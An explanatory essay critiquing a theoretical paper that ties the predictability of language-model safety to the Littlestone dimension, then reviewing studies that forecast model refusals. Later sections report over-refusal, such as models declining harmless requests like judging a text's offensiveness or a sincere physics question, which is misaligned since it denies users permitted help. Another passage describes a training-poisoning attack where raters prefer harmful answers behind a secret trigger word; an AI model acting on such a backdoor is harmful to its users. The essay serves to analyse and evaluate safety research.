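This conclusion, which Spelda and Stritecky call Proposition 1, is about what a real model will write, but everything before it is about the best bound for an ideal learner. In the proof, they do not explain why not knowing the bound should make an individual response unpredictable.

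Their main result, Theorem 1, extends this to attackers. Under the theorem, honest and malicious users alike will find it hard to predict how many mistakes the model will make if they can only send prompts and look up whether a given token occurs in a given safe response. Spelda and Stritecky call this "safety symmetry".

In the half of the argument about attackers, Spelda and Stritecky compare a model's safety rules to the constraints in a Label Cover puzzle, where the goal is to label the points of a network so that every linked pair satisfies a constraint. Manurangsi and Rubinstein had shown how to turn these puzzles into lists of rules whose dimension is hard to approximate. If the safe responses form such a list, as Spelda and Stritecky suppose, attackers cannot reconstruct the mistake tree in polynomial time, so they cannot find out how the safety constraints combine. If they could,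 they would know "precisely what to attack".

### Why unpredictability might help

Neither honest users nor attackers can predict a model perfectly, but Spelda and Stritecky think this symmetry favours honest users. A responsible developer can still test the model and repair the faults it finds, which makes the model safer for those users, while attackers cannot plan a reliable attack.

The symmetry breaks if attackers have influenced the training. Spelda and Stritecky discuss an attack in which some of the people rating a model's answers prefer harmful ones whenever the request contains a secret trigger word. These raters know which unsafe responses they have planted, but an auditor does not, so the unpredictability favours the attackers.

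Openness causes a similar problem. Some developers have experimented with letting the public help decide how a model should behave. If the public process produces the safe responses used in training, attackers can read them. Spelda and Stritecky propose collecting preferences publicly, extracting general principles from them, and using those principles to write a second set of responses that stays private. The developer would train the model only on the private set.

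But the difficulty of calculating the Littlestone dimension probably doesn't hide anything. Manurangsi and Rubinstein's result holds even when the whole table is visible, so someone could know every safe response and still be unable to calculate the dimension quickly. Theorem 1 also lets attackers look up any token in any safe response, and with enough lookups they could read the whole table. Spelda and Stritecky could answer that a real table is far too big for that, but then the responses would be protected by the table's size rather than by the difficulty of calculating the dimension.

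Most attackers don't need the safe responses. A person who wants instructions for a weapon will accept any answer that works, however many tokens it shares with the ideal refusal. Spelda and Stritecky concede that attacks remain possible and say that the hard part is making the model precisely contradict the preferred safe response, but few attackers would want that. Keeping the training responses private also has limited value when the trained model gives similar responses to anyone who asks.

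### Six requests about a theory paper

Spelda and Stritecky illustrate the argument with a question from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper about what we can learn from the fact that the Littlestone dimension is hard to compute. They ask the reader to suppose that this request is restricted because an answer such as "use more resources" would waste computing power and harm the environment. Their safe response is a sentence based on the paper: "There is no efficient learner that can commit to a concrete mistake bound." Using GPT-4o's tokenizer, they count 13 steps along this sentence and take 13 as its mistake bound.

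They report six requests:

| Model | What the prompt added to the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | The paper's title and section number | A different sentence, which they judged safe |
| GPT-4o | The same, with the full paper attached | Began with the safe sentence, as predicted |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The same, with the full paper attached | Began with the safe sentence, as predicted |
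| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same, with the full paper attached | Success, by their account |
| o3-mini | The same, with the full paper attached | Success, by their account |
| GPT-4o | A false hint that an efficient learner of this kind exists | An answer they judged unsafe |

For the two requests that began with the safe sentence, they also predicted a mistake bound of at least 13 for GPT-4o and at least 14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which splits text differently. They count both predictions as correct. But both models reproduced the safe sentence's 13 words exactly, so the models made no mistakes when measured against those words. The figures of 13 and 14 come from the length of the sentence, not from a count of errors.

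The successful predictions show that a model given a document and told which section holds the answer may copy a particular sentence from the document. The first request was supposed to illustrate unpredictability, but Spelda and Stritecky report no failed forecast for it. They judged the answer safe, so a prediction of a safe answer would have been correct.

The paper gives one answer to each request. None of the requests was harmful, and none of the answers was a refusal. The examples show what is meant by steering a model according to Spelda and Stritecky, who call the evidence only "indicative". They cannot show how often anyone could predict a response to a request that a model has been trained to refuse.

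The answer they judged unsafe is also partly true. GPT-4o wrote that a learner can efficiently commit to a mistake bound without knowing the Littlestone dimension. The halving algorithm does this because its bound, log₂ N, depends only on N, the number of rules.

### The worst case and a single request

The same fact about halving weakens the claim that nobody can bound the mistakes. As Manurangsi and Rubinstein note, the Littlestone dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. A developer with a list of a million safe responses could easily calculate that an ideal learner would make at most 19 mistakes on it. Closely approximating the exact dimension is hard, and Spelda and Stritecky could fairly reply that a bound of 19 is of little use if the true dimension is 1.

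Knowing the exact dimension would not help much with a single request either. If it were 13, the ideal learner might make anywhere from 0 to 13 mistakes on any particular response. Littlestone also points out that we cannot tell from a mistake bound how early the mistakes will come, because the adversary can repeat one item any number of times before moving on to harder ones.

A rule can be easy to predict even if it has no mistake bound. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1 and refuses if the score is above a threshold that the forecaster does not know. Sutherland and Hu (2025) prove in their course notes, *Online Learning*, that the Littlestone dimension of such threshold rules is infinite. The adversary always picks a request whose score is the midpoint of the range where the threshold might still be, then declares the forecaster's guess wrong.

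Now suppose that requests arrive at random from a fixed source, and that the forecaster has already seen the scores and outcomes of 999 of them. The next forecast can be wrong only if the new score falls between the highest score among the requests the model answered and the lowest among those it refused. Of all 1,000 requests, the new one would then be either the closest below the threshold or the closest above it. Each of the 1,000 was equally likely to come last, so the chance of a wrong forecast is at most 0.2%.

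Attackers do not choose requests at random, which is again the best defence of worst-case analysis and a good reason to care about mistake bounds. But Spelda and Stritecky's conclusion covers every restricted request, including the routine ones. Manurangsi and Rubinstein draw almost the opposite lesson from their own result. They reason that if the dimension is hard to compute, the worst items are also hard for an adversary to find, and they wonder whether the mistake-bound model is therefore "too pessimistic".

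### A language model is a different kind of learner

The Standard Optimal Algorithm narrows down its list because it learns the correct label after every guess. In Spelda and Stritecky's version, the algorithm discards every safe response that disagrees with the safest one about the latest token. A deployed model is not told whether each token was right as it writes, and it does not calculate Littlestone dimensions. Since the model never runs the algorithm, the algorithm's slowness is not evidence about what the model will write.

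The Littlestone dimension is a lower limit on worst-case mistakes for every learner that always makes the same guess in the same situation. That could support Spelda and Stritecky's argument for such learners, but language models usually draw their tokens at random. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) proved that a different quantity, the randomised Littlestone dimension, governs the expected number of mistakes for learners that use chance. In the example with "sorry" and "instead", a learner that tosses a coin for each guess can expect one mistake rather than two. Both limits apply to the worst rule on the list, and a particular request may be much easier.

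A newer branch of theory fits language models better. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, study an algorithm that receives valid examples one at a time and must produce new ones. A "language" here is a set of valid outputs, which could be the set of acceptable responses. *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) emphasises that the algorithm gets no feedback on whether its own outputs were valid. Even so, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold prove that if there are N candidate languages, the algorithm can limit its invalid outputs to log₂ N in total.

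*No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) connects this to the Littlestone dimension. If a class of languages has dimension d, some generator produces at most d × log(1 + T/d) invalid outputs over T rounds, up to a constant factor. The paper also describes a class that would support Spelda and Stritecky's argument, in which every output is valid except for a finite set unknown to the generator. For any number of rounds, some choice of that set makes all the generator's outputs invalid, so its mistakes cannot be bounded in advance. This result needs no assumption about computing time.

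Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, found another obstacle: a generator can need an infeasibly large number of examples even for quite simple families of languages. Spelda and Stritecky could use such results to argue that it is hard to learn to respond safely, but they would have to rebuild their argument because generation and prediction are separate problems. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites earlier proofs that some classes allow generation but not prediction, and that others allow prediction but not generation. A rebuilt argument would still be about learning, whereas a refusal forecaster predicts the behavior of a model that has finished its training.

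### What a set of tokens leaves out

The advice "You should never mix bleach and ammonia and always open a window" contains exactly the same words as "You should always mix bleach and ammonia and never open a window," so a table that records only which tokens a response contains cannot distinguish the two.

Spelda and Stritecky have a partial answer. Their notation lets them check whether a token occurs at a particular position in a response, as well as whether it occurs at all. A table with a row for every combination of token and position would preserve word order, but it would be much larger.

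But comparing responses position by position measures how closely they match a chosen text, which is a poor measure of safety. GPT-4o's first answer in the demonstration began with "There is", like the safe sentence, and then diverged from it, yet Spelda and Stritecky judged it safe. Replacing "no" with "an" in the safe sentence changes only one position but reverses the meaning. The altered sentence is essentially the false hint in their last request, yet it would count as far safer than the answer they approved because it has fewer mistakes. They could avoid this by listing every acceptable wording as a separate safe response, but then they would have no single safest response to count mistakes against.

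### Length is not dimension

The figure of 13 is also too high for the demonstration. A mistake tree of depth 13 has 2¹³ = 8,192 paths, each requiring a different response. But the demonstration identifies only one safe response in advance, and a list containing only that response has dimension 0. Spelda and Stritecky also place GPT-4o's first answer in a class of depth 54 because it is 54 steps long. A tree that deep would require about 18 quadrillion different safe responses.

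Spelda and Stritecky's definition of a mistake tree may explain this. They adapt it from *On Computable Online Learning* (Hasrati and Ben-David, 2023), where every pattern of labels must have a rule that fits it, but different patterns can have different rules. Spelda and Stritecky's wording requires a single response to fit every pattern, which is impossible because the response would have to both contain and lack the token at the top of the tree.

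A tree of depth 13 may well exist, but the number of safe responses does not prove it, even though a language model can produce far more than 8,192 of them. In Littlestone's example, there are a billion rules but only one possible mistake. To prove that the tree exists, someone would have to present one in which every path leads to a safe response, and counting the tokens in one sentence does not do this.

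### Hard lists and real models

This is a worst-case result, so a fast algorithm may still exist for a particular list of rules. Manurangsi and Rubinstein built their hard lists from Label Cover puzzles, and wrote that it is "not at all clear" that any particular application is therefore intractable. Nobody has shown that the safe responses of GPT-4o, or of any other model, form a hard list.

Spelda and Stritecky word much of their argument conditionally. They write that alignment "can" become unpredictable, and that in an ideal situation the hardness of the construction would protect the safe responses. A developer might then try to create a hard list on purpose. But the rules in the construction encode partial solutions to a puzzle, and it is unclear how one of them could also be a readable answer that declines a request and offers other help.

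### Forecasting without a bound

Someone can predict a refusal without knowing any mistake bound. A forecaster who sees that a model is very likely to begin with "I", as in "I cannot", has good reason to predict a refusal, even without a table of safe responses. Spelda and Stritecky also predicted their models' answers without calculating a dimension. They acknowledge this and explain that they already knew the safe response, which Theorem 1 does not allow.

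Predicting a refusal, though, requires much less knowledge. If a user asks for a nerve-agent recipe, anyone can guess that the developer wants the model to decline. The forecaster doesn't need to know the exact wording of the ideal refusal, which may be secret. The forecaster still has to judge whether the model will do what its developer wants, and the model's past behaviour is evidence about that even when nobody knows the bound on its mistakes.

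Spelda and Stritecky's best response is that such forecasts carry no guarantee. This is a fair point if "predict" means stating a limit that holds for every restricted request, but they would then have to withdraw the broader claim about individual responses.

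## Whether the hardness result behind the mistake-bound argument still stands

The argument that nobody can bound a model's mistakes in advance depends on the Littlestone dimension being hard to approximate. Spelda and Stritecky cite two papers for this, the 2017 one by Manurangsi and Rubinstein and a later one by Manurangsi with stronger results. Many of the theorems in these papers assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) or something closely related, and so lost their support in October 2026. Others rest on an unrelated assumption about hidden patterns in random networks.

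### What "hard to approximate" means

The input is a table with one row for each item and one column for each rule, and n is the number of entries. An algorithm approximates the dimension within a factor r if its answer always lies between the true value divided by r and the true value. If the true dimension is 10, an algorithm accurate within a factor of 2 may return anything from 5 to 10. One accurate within a factor of 1.1 must return 10, since dimensions are whole numbers.

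A table of 1,024 tokens and 1,024 responses has about a million entries, and its dimension is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10. To check whether the dimension is at least d, a simple algorithm tries each token at the top of the mistake tree, splits the responses into those that contain the token and those that don't, and checks in the same way whether both groups have dimension at least d − 1. For d = 10, this can take (2 × 1,024)¹⁰, or about 10³³, checks. A machine that made 10¹⁸ checks a second would need about 40 million years. If an algorithm took only n² steps, where n is the number of entries, the same machine would finish in about a millionth of a second.

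For a table of size n, the simple algorithm takes n^O(log n) time, where O(log n) means at most a constant times log n. This running time, called quasi-polynomial, grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

The dimension of this table is easy to estimate roughly. It is between 0 and 10, so unless it is 0, always answering 1 is accurate within a factor of 10. The hardness theorems are about narrowing that range quickly for tables in general, and particular kinds of table can be much easier. For example, *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) derives exact dimensions for rules that output yes inside an interval and no outside it.

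### What Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved

The usual assumption that P ≠ NP is not enough to show that the dimension is hard to compute. If computing it were NP-hard, the simple algorithm could be used to solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, which most researchers doubt is possible. Manurangsi and Rubinstein therefore used a stronger assumption about 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", and the problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cN) time on formulas with N variables. Randomised ETH extends this to algorithms that make random choices.

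If randomised ETH holds, their theorem implies that, for some small ε > 0, no algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension within a factor of 1 + ε much faster than it can be calculated exactly. Specifically, the theorem rules out running times of n^((log n)^(1−o(1))), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

Roughly, the proof turns a formula with N variables into a table with n = 2^√N entries, whose dimension shows whether the formula is satisfiable. Since log n is √N, n^(log n) is 2^N. An algorithm that approximates the dimension in much less than n^(log n) time would therefore solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows.

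Even if randomised ETH had been true, the theorem would not have ruled out a fast algorithm that approximates the dimension within a factor of 2. That would have been accurate enough for a developer who wants to know whether to expect about 5 mistakes or about 50.

### Stronger results from bicliques

*Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) closed this gap under several assumptions. A biclique is two groups of points in a network, with every point in one group linked to every point in the other. Manurangsi turns a network with items on one side and rules on the other into a table that labels each item-rule pair yes or no. The label is no if the item and rule are not linked, and is decided by a coin toss if they are.

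Suppose the network contains a biclique of t items and 2^t rules. The labels in that part of the table are all coin tosses, and with 2^t rules, every pattern of labels on half of the items probably occurs. An adversary can then contradict every guess about those items, so the dimension is at least t/2.

Now suppose there is no biclique of that size. A learner can guess "no" while at least 2^t rules remain. Each mistake reveals an item that all the remaining rules label "yes". After t mistakes, fewer than 2^t rules can remain, because otherwise those rules and the t items would form a biclique of that size. The learner then switches to halving and makes fewer than t further mistakes, so the dimension is less than 2t.

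An algorithm that approximated the dimension well could thus distinguish networks with large bicliques from networks with only small ones. If that task is hard, then approximating the dimension well is also hard. Manurangsi's evidence that the task is hard comes from ETH and three other assumptions.

*Gap-ETH*, a stronger form of ETH, is the hypothesis that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every choice of values violates at least a fixed fraction of the conditions.

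The *Planted Clique Hypothesis* concerns networks of N points in which a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. A clique is a group of points that are all linked to one another. With a million points, such a network will rarely contain a clique of more than about 40. Someone may then secretly choose a larger group of N^δ points, where δ > 0 is fixed, and link all its members. The hypothesis is that, for some δ, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether this has happened. The *Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis* extends this to algorithms that run in N^o(log N) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than log N.

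| Assumption | What it rules out for a table of size n | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised ETH | Approximation within 1 + ε, for some small ε, in much less than n^(log n) time | Refuted |
| ETH | Polynomial-time approximation within any factor that grows more slowly than log n / (log log n)^ξ, for some constant ξ | Refuted |
| Gap-ETH | Polynomial-time approximation within any factor that grows more slowly than log n | Refuted |
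| Planted Clique | Polynomial-time approximation within any constant factor | Open |
| Strongish Planted Clique | The same as Gap-ETH, and also approximation within any constant factor in n^o(log n) time | Open |

ETH and Gap-ETH also ruled out constant-factor approximation in slightly more than polynomial time, with an exponent of roughly (log n)^(1/3).

None of these results shows that learning is slow. In the biclique proof, the learner is fast, and the adversary has the hard task of finding the items that cause mistakes. Manurangsi leaves open whether an efficient learner could always make at most twice the optimal number of mistakes.

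### The refutation of ETH

OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October 2026, with a proof that the Lean proof checker had verified, and Anthropic then released its own. Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, it solves 3-SAT with N variables in time

2^O(N × log log N / √(log N)).

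Under ETH, the exponent must be at least a fixed fraction of N. Here the fraction is a constant times log log N / √(log N), which shrinks towards zero very slowly. Ignoring the constant, it is 0.97 for 2²⁰ variables, 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The algorithm uses no randomness, so it refutes randomised ETH too. Gap-ETH also fails because it implies ETH. The theorems that assumed any of these hypotheses remain valid as "if–then" statements, but they are no longer evidence that the dimension is hard to approximate. Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH could still be true.

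It also doesn't provide a fast way to compute the dimension. The proofs turn 3-SAT formulas into tables, so a fast algorithm for tables would also solve 3-SAT quickly, but a fast algorithm for 3-SAT need not help with tables. The new algorithms are also useless in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a formula must be before Anthropic's method overtakes the best existing ones. Even with the paper's improvements, a formula with equal numbers of variables and conditions would need about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated threshold is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. The threshold for OpenAI's algorithm is even higher.

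Someone who wants the exact dimension of the million-entry table is therefore no better off than before October.

### Whether Planted Clique still holds

Three of Manurangsi's theorems assume a version of Planted Clique and do not use ETH. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, report that after decades of work nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for hidden cliques much smaller than √N (1,000 points in a network of a million). Researchers have also proved that several broad families of algorithms fail on such cliques. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, proved that most versions of the conjecture must be true or false together.

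Kunisky and Mao wrote in September 2026, a month before ETH was refuted, but nobody appears to have refuted Planted Clique since. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not give an obvious way to do it. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that, for a related clique problem, the direct translations into a SAT formula need either ever longer conditions or too many extra variables for the new algorithms to help.

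However, people's long failure to refute Planted Clique is weaker evidence for it than it used to be, because AI might now help refute it. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another standard assumption about finding cliques, and it credits the result almost entirely to AI.

For now, Spelda and Stritecky could replace randomised ETH with Planted Clique and get a stronger conclusion about approximation, since the new theorem covers every constant factor. But this would not repair the half of their argument about attackers, which relies on the Label Cover puzzles of the 2017 construction. Manurangsi says that construction does not seem to work with Planted Clique. In the biclique construction, coin tosses determine which items a rule labels yes, and it is hard to see how a list of readable safe responses could have this form.

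Planted Clique has one advantage over ETH in that it concerns typical random networks rather than a few contrived ones. Hard tables are therefore common among those the construction produces. This does not imply that they are common among tables of real responses, because a language model's word choices are nothing like independent coin tosses.

### Weaker substitutes for ETH

Other researchers have tried to save ETH-based results by replacing ETH with a weaker assumption, Weak ETH, under which 3-SAT with N variables cannot be solved in 2^(N^(1−ε)) time for any constant ε > 0. OpenAI's algorithm does not contradict Weak ETH, because its exponent is smaller than N but larger than N^0.99 once N is large enough. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that Weak ETH is equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed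 in 1990. It also shows that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under Weak ETH with a slightly smaller exponent, and extends the method to approximation and randomized algorithms.

Manurangsi proposed the same assumption within days of the refutation, under the name Almost-ETH, in a revision of *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2016). The revision describes ETH and Gap-ETH as false and proves a slightly weaker version of the paper's main theorem under the new assumption. That paper is about a different problem, finding the most densely linked group of points in a network. Manurangsi does not appear to have revised either paper on the Littlestone dimension.

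The same repair seems to work for them. The biclique proof contains an adjustable number r. It turns a formula with N variables into a network of size n, where log n is about N/√r, and the ratio between the large and small bicliques is about N/r². Suppose r = N^(2δ) for a small δ > 0. Then

log n ≈ N^(1−δ) and ratio ≈ N^(1−4δ).

A polynomial-time approximation algorithm would now solve 3-SAT in 2^O(N^(1−δ)) time, contradicting the randomised version of Weak ETH. The proof also has to start from formulas with a gap, but the known way of creating the gap makes them only slightly longer. The ratio is nearly log n when δ is small, so this rules out polynomial-time approximation within a factor of (log n)^(1−ε) for every ε > 0, which is almost as strong as the result under ETH.

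The 2017 theorem should still hold too, since its running-time bound already allowed for a small loss in the exponent. Its proof would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm even if 3-SAT needed only 2^(N^0.6) time. The theorem would stop being useful if someone solved 3-SAT in about 2^√N time, because building the table already takes that long.

These repairs depend on the new assumption, Weak ETH. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theoretical computer scientists disagree about whether Weak ETH is reasonable. The main attraction of Weak ETH is that the algorithms that broke ETH do not break it, and those algorithms were a surprise.

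### When a circuit replaces the table

A full table is an impractical way to describe what a language model can write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁶⁵ possible responses of 13 tokens, too many for anyone to read. Even a polynomial-time algorithm for tables would therefore not have helped a developer, so ETH was not the main obstacle.

A better description is a circuit that takes the number of a response and the number of a token, and returns yes if that response contains that token. A language model with a length limit is close to being such a circuit. If the response's number seeds all the random choices, the circuit can run the model to produce the response and then check it for the token. The circuit would also have to leave out unsafe responses, which requires a reliable way to recognise them.

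Marcus Schaefer proved in 2000 that computing the Littlestone dimension is PSPACE-complete (as hard as any problem in PSPACE) when the input is a circuit. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would imply P = PSPACE and therefore P = NP. The result does not depend on ETH or Planted Clique. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers of *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle it soon.

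Spelda and Stritecky could therefore keep their claim that nobody can calculate the best mistake bound efficiently in general, and base it on a much safer assumption. Schaefer's theorem covers only calculating the dimension exactly, so they would still need Planted Clique or Weak ETH for the claim that approximating it is hard. The hardness results based on those two assumptions carry over to circuits because a circuit can contain a whole table.

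The cruder bound from halving is still easy to compute, and would be only 215 mistakes even if all 10⁶⁵ responses were on the list. Running the halving algorithm is harder, because in each round it must find the label that most of the remaining responses give, and no fast way to do this is known for circuits in general.

The earlier objections still apply when circuits replace tables. The circuit for a particular model's safe responses may be an easy case, and a forecaster can predict a refusal without knowing the mistake bound.

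## Forecasts from the request's text and from the model itself

Regardless of the theorems about the limits of prediction, anyone can build a forecaster and count its mistakes on a few hundred requests. The kind that needs the least compute uses only the request's text. Another kind describes the request to the model and asks whether it would refuse. Both can do better than always making the same forecast, but the published accuracies do not show by how much.

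### Forecasting from the words alone

Reuter and Schulze tried the text-only approach on ChatGPT in 2023. They sent it 1,706 prompts and labelled the answers by hand. More than half of the prompts were questions from Quora, which had labelled them sincere or "insincere", meaning intended to shock or to make a point. Reuter and Schulze used the hand-labelled answers to train a classifier that recognises refusals in ChatGPT's answers with 96.5% accuracy, then used it to label the answers to another 10,000 Quora questions. They trained a second classifier on those machine labels to predict refusals from the questions alone. It was right on 76% of 985 hand-labelled Quora questions.

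That figure comes from a version that used BERT, a small language model from Google. Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word or short phrase, came close at 73.9%, and its weights are easy to inspect. Strong predictors of refusal included "trump", plural names for groups of people such as "girls" and "muslims", and insults such as "stupid". The phrase "what are" predicted compliance. Reuter and Schulze could not tell whether ChatGPT avoided controversial figures or whether people who mention them tend to ask questions it would refuse anyway.

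ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, or about 69% overall. Always predicting compliance would therefore have been 69% accurate, and BERT made a little over a fifth fewer errors than that. Knowing only whether each question was sincere would not have raised the accuracy above 69%, because ChatGPT complied with most questions in both groups. Ranking the questions by sincerity would still have given an AUC of about 0.72. Reuter and Schulze report only accuracies, so it is unclear whether BERT ranked the questions any better.

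A single word can change the outcome. ChatGPT told a joke about men but refused to tell one about women.

No later study appears to have trained a text-only forecaster for a named model on this scale, and none appears to have asked people to predict refusals. Text classifiers now serve mainly as a baseline for other methods. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier much like the 2023 logistic regression, and treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it outperforms the classifier.

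The main improvement since 2023 is that a general-purpose language model can now read the text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 conversations with smaller models and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change what the smaller model did. Opus did no better when it could also use three tools that read the smaller model's activations. The behaviours ranged from coding errors to invented file names, so this is only indirect evidence about refusals, but it suggests that a capable model can learn a lot from text.

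### What the text leaves out

Different models can respond differently to the same request. Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on the same protein-design requests, and the share of direct refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A forecaster that uses only the request's text must make the same forecast for every model.

What a predictor learns about one model may partly carry over to another. *DeflectBench* (2026), which asks models to produce misleading arguments, found a correlation of 0.68 between the refusal rates of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 across its prompts. Every other pair among its four models had a correlation below 0.13 in absolute value. But the other two models rarely refused, so their rates had little room to vary together.

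Refusals also change with new model versions, in ways that a forecaster trained on earlier versions would not capture. Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model's refusals separated dual-use requests, such as those involving dangerous toxins, from benign ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on this measure than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at catching the dual-use requests.

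System prompts affect refusal rates much more in some models than in others. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on a subset of 36 requests. The refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

Whether a model refuses can depend just as much on how the user reaches it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on its website but gave a score every time through the programming interface that developers use. The website may add a system prompt or filters that the user never sees. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) therefore counted blocks by a provider's separate classifier apart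 from the model's own refusals.

Harmless requests that sound harmful are hard to forecast for a different reason. The text contains the information needed, but its most obvious words are misleading. ChatGPT refused to tell a sincere Quora user how destructive a bomb made from all the world's uranium would be. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) studies refusals of harmless tasks, such as translating or rephrasing an unpleasant text. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Llama 2 13B declined to judge whether a text was offensive 74% of the time when the prompt did not insist on an answer. A forecaster that reacts to alarming words would correctly predict some of these refusals, but only for models that make the same mistake.

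### Asking the model

Gondil avoided some of these gaps by asking the model that would later receive the request. The test used 300 requests on ten topics, among them weapons, drugs, fraud and self-harm. Each topic had five requests at each of four harm levels and ten at the middle level, "borderline". The two lowest levels were clearly safe questions and edgy but benign ones, and the two highest were "likely harmful" and "clearly harmful" requests. Every request came in three wordings, which makes 900 trials per model. (Llama had 1,070.)

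The model made each forecast and answered the request in separate conversations. With each forecast, it also rated its confidence and the request's harmfulness from 1 to 5. An automatic classifier labeled each answer as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and the main analysis counted both kinds of refusal as refusals.

The last four columns below show accuracy by how many of a request's three wordings the model refused.

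| Model | Always predicting compliance | Model's own forecasts | None | One | Two | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 74% | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 74% | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 60% | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | unclear | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

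Gondil does not report the base rates in the second column, but they can be calculated from other published figures. Relative to these base rates, GPT-5.2 did better than its accuracy suggests. Its forecasts avoided about 72% of the mistakes it would have made by always making the same prediction, close to Sonnet 4's 73%. Sonnet 4.5 avoided about 84%.

These gains are far larger than BERT's, but the tests are not comparable because the Quora questions included fewer easy cases. Outside the borderline level, half of Gondil's requests were clearly safe or edgy but benign, and a quarter were plainly harmful.

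Sonnet 4.5's confidence ratings helped identify which of its forecasts were likely to be right. It gave the top rating, 5, to 85% of its forecasts, and 98.3% of those were right. The other 15% must have been right only about 80% of the time, so a developer could send those requests to a person for review. The same method would fail with Llama, whose most confident forecasts were right 76.3% of the time, less often than its forecasts overall. It would also miss most of GPT-5.2's mistakes, since 80% of them had the top rating.

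Accuracy also varied by topic. The Claude models correctly predicted 98.9% to 100% of their responses on hate speech but did worst on weapons, where legitimate and harmful questions overlap. GPT-5.2 was least accurate on hate speech, at 82.2%.

### Sensitivity and bias

A forecaster can make mistakes because it cannot tell refusals from compliance or because it predicts one of them too readily. Gondil separates these with two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant answers for which it had predicted a refusal. The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, written d′, and bias, written c, are

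d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A high d′ means the forecaster separates refusal from compliance well. A negative c means it leans towards predicting refusal, and a positive c means it leans towards predicting compliance.

Sonnet 4 made 60 false alarms and missed 3 refusals. Its published d′ and c imply that it refused about 235 of the 900 wordings, so it predicted 232 refusals correctly and complied with 665 requests. Since z is infinite for rates of 0 and 1, Gondil adds a half to each count and 1 to each total:

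hit rate = 232.5 / 236 = 0.985, and z(0.985) = 2.17

false-alarm rate = 60.5 / 666 = 0.091, and z(0.091) = −1.34

d′ = 2.17 + 1.34 = 3.51

c = −½ × (2.17 − 1.34) ≈ −0.42

Sonnet 4.5 had a lower sensitivity than Sonnet 4, at 3.25, but made fewer mistakes because it leaned towards predicting compliance (a bias of +0.33). Both models complied with about three-quarters of the requests, so this leaning caused few errors, while Sonnet 4's leaning towards predicting refusal caused its 60 false alarms. Gondil suggests that newer models represent their safety policies more explicitly. The sensitivities do not support that, although Sonnet 4.5 was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.017 against 0.048 for Sonnet 4.

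GPT-5.2 had a d′ of 2.40 and a bias of +0.18. Llama's d′ of 3.29 and bias of −0.86 do not fit its other results. Those two figures and its accuracy together imply that it refused fewer than 10% of requests, but its accuracies by category imply that it refused nearly 40%. The comparison between Llama and the other models therefore needs checking against the raw data.

### Requests near the boundary

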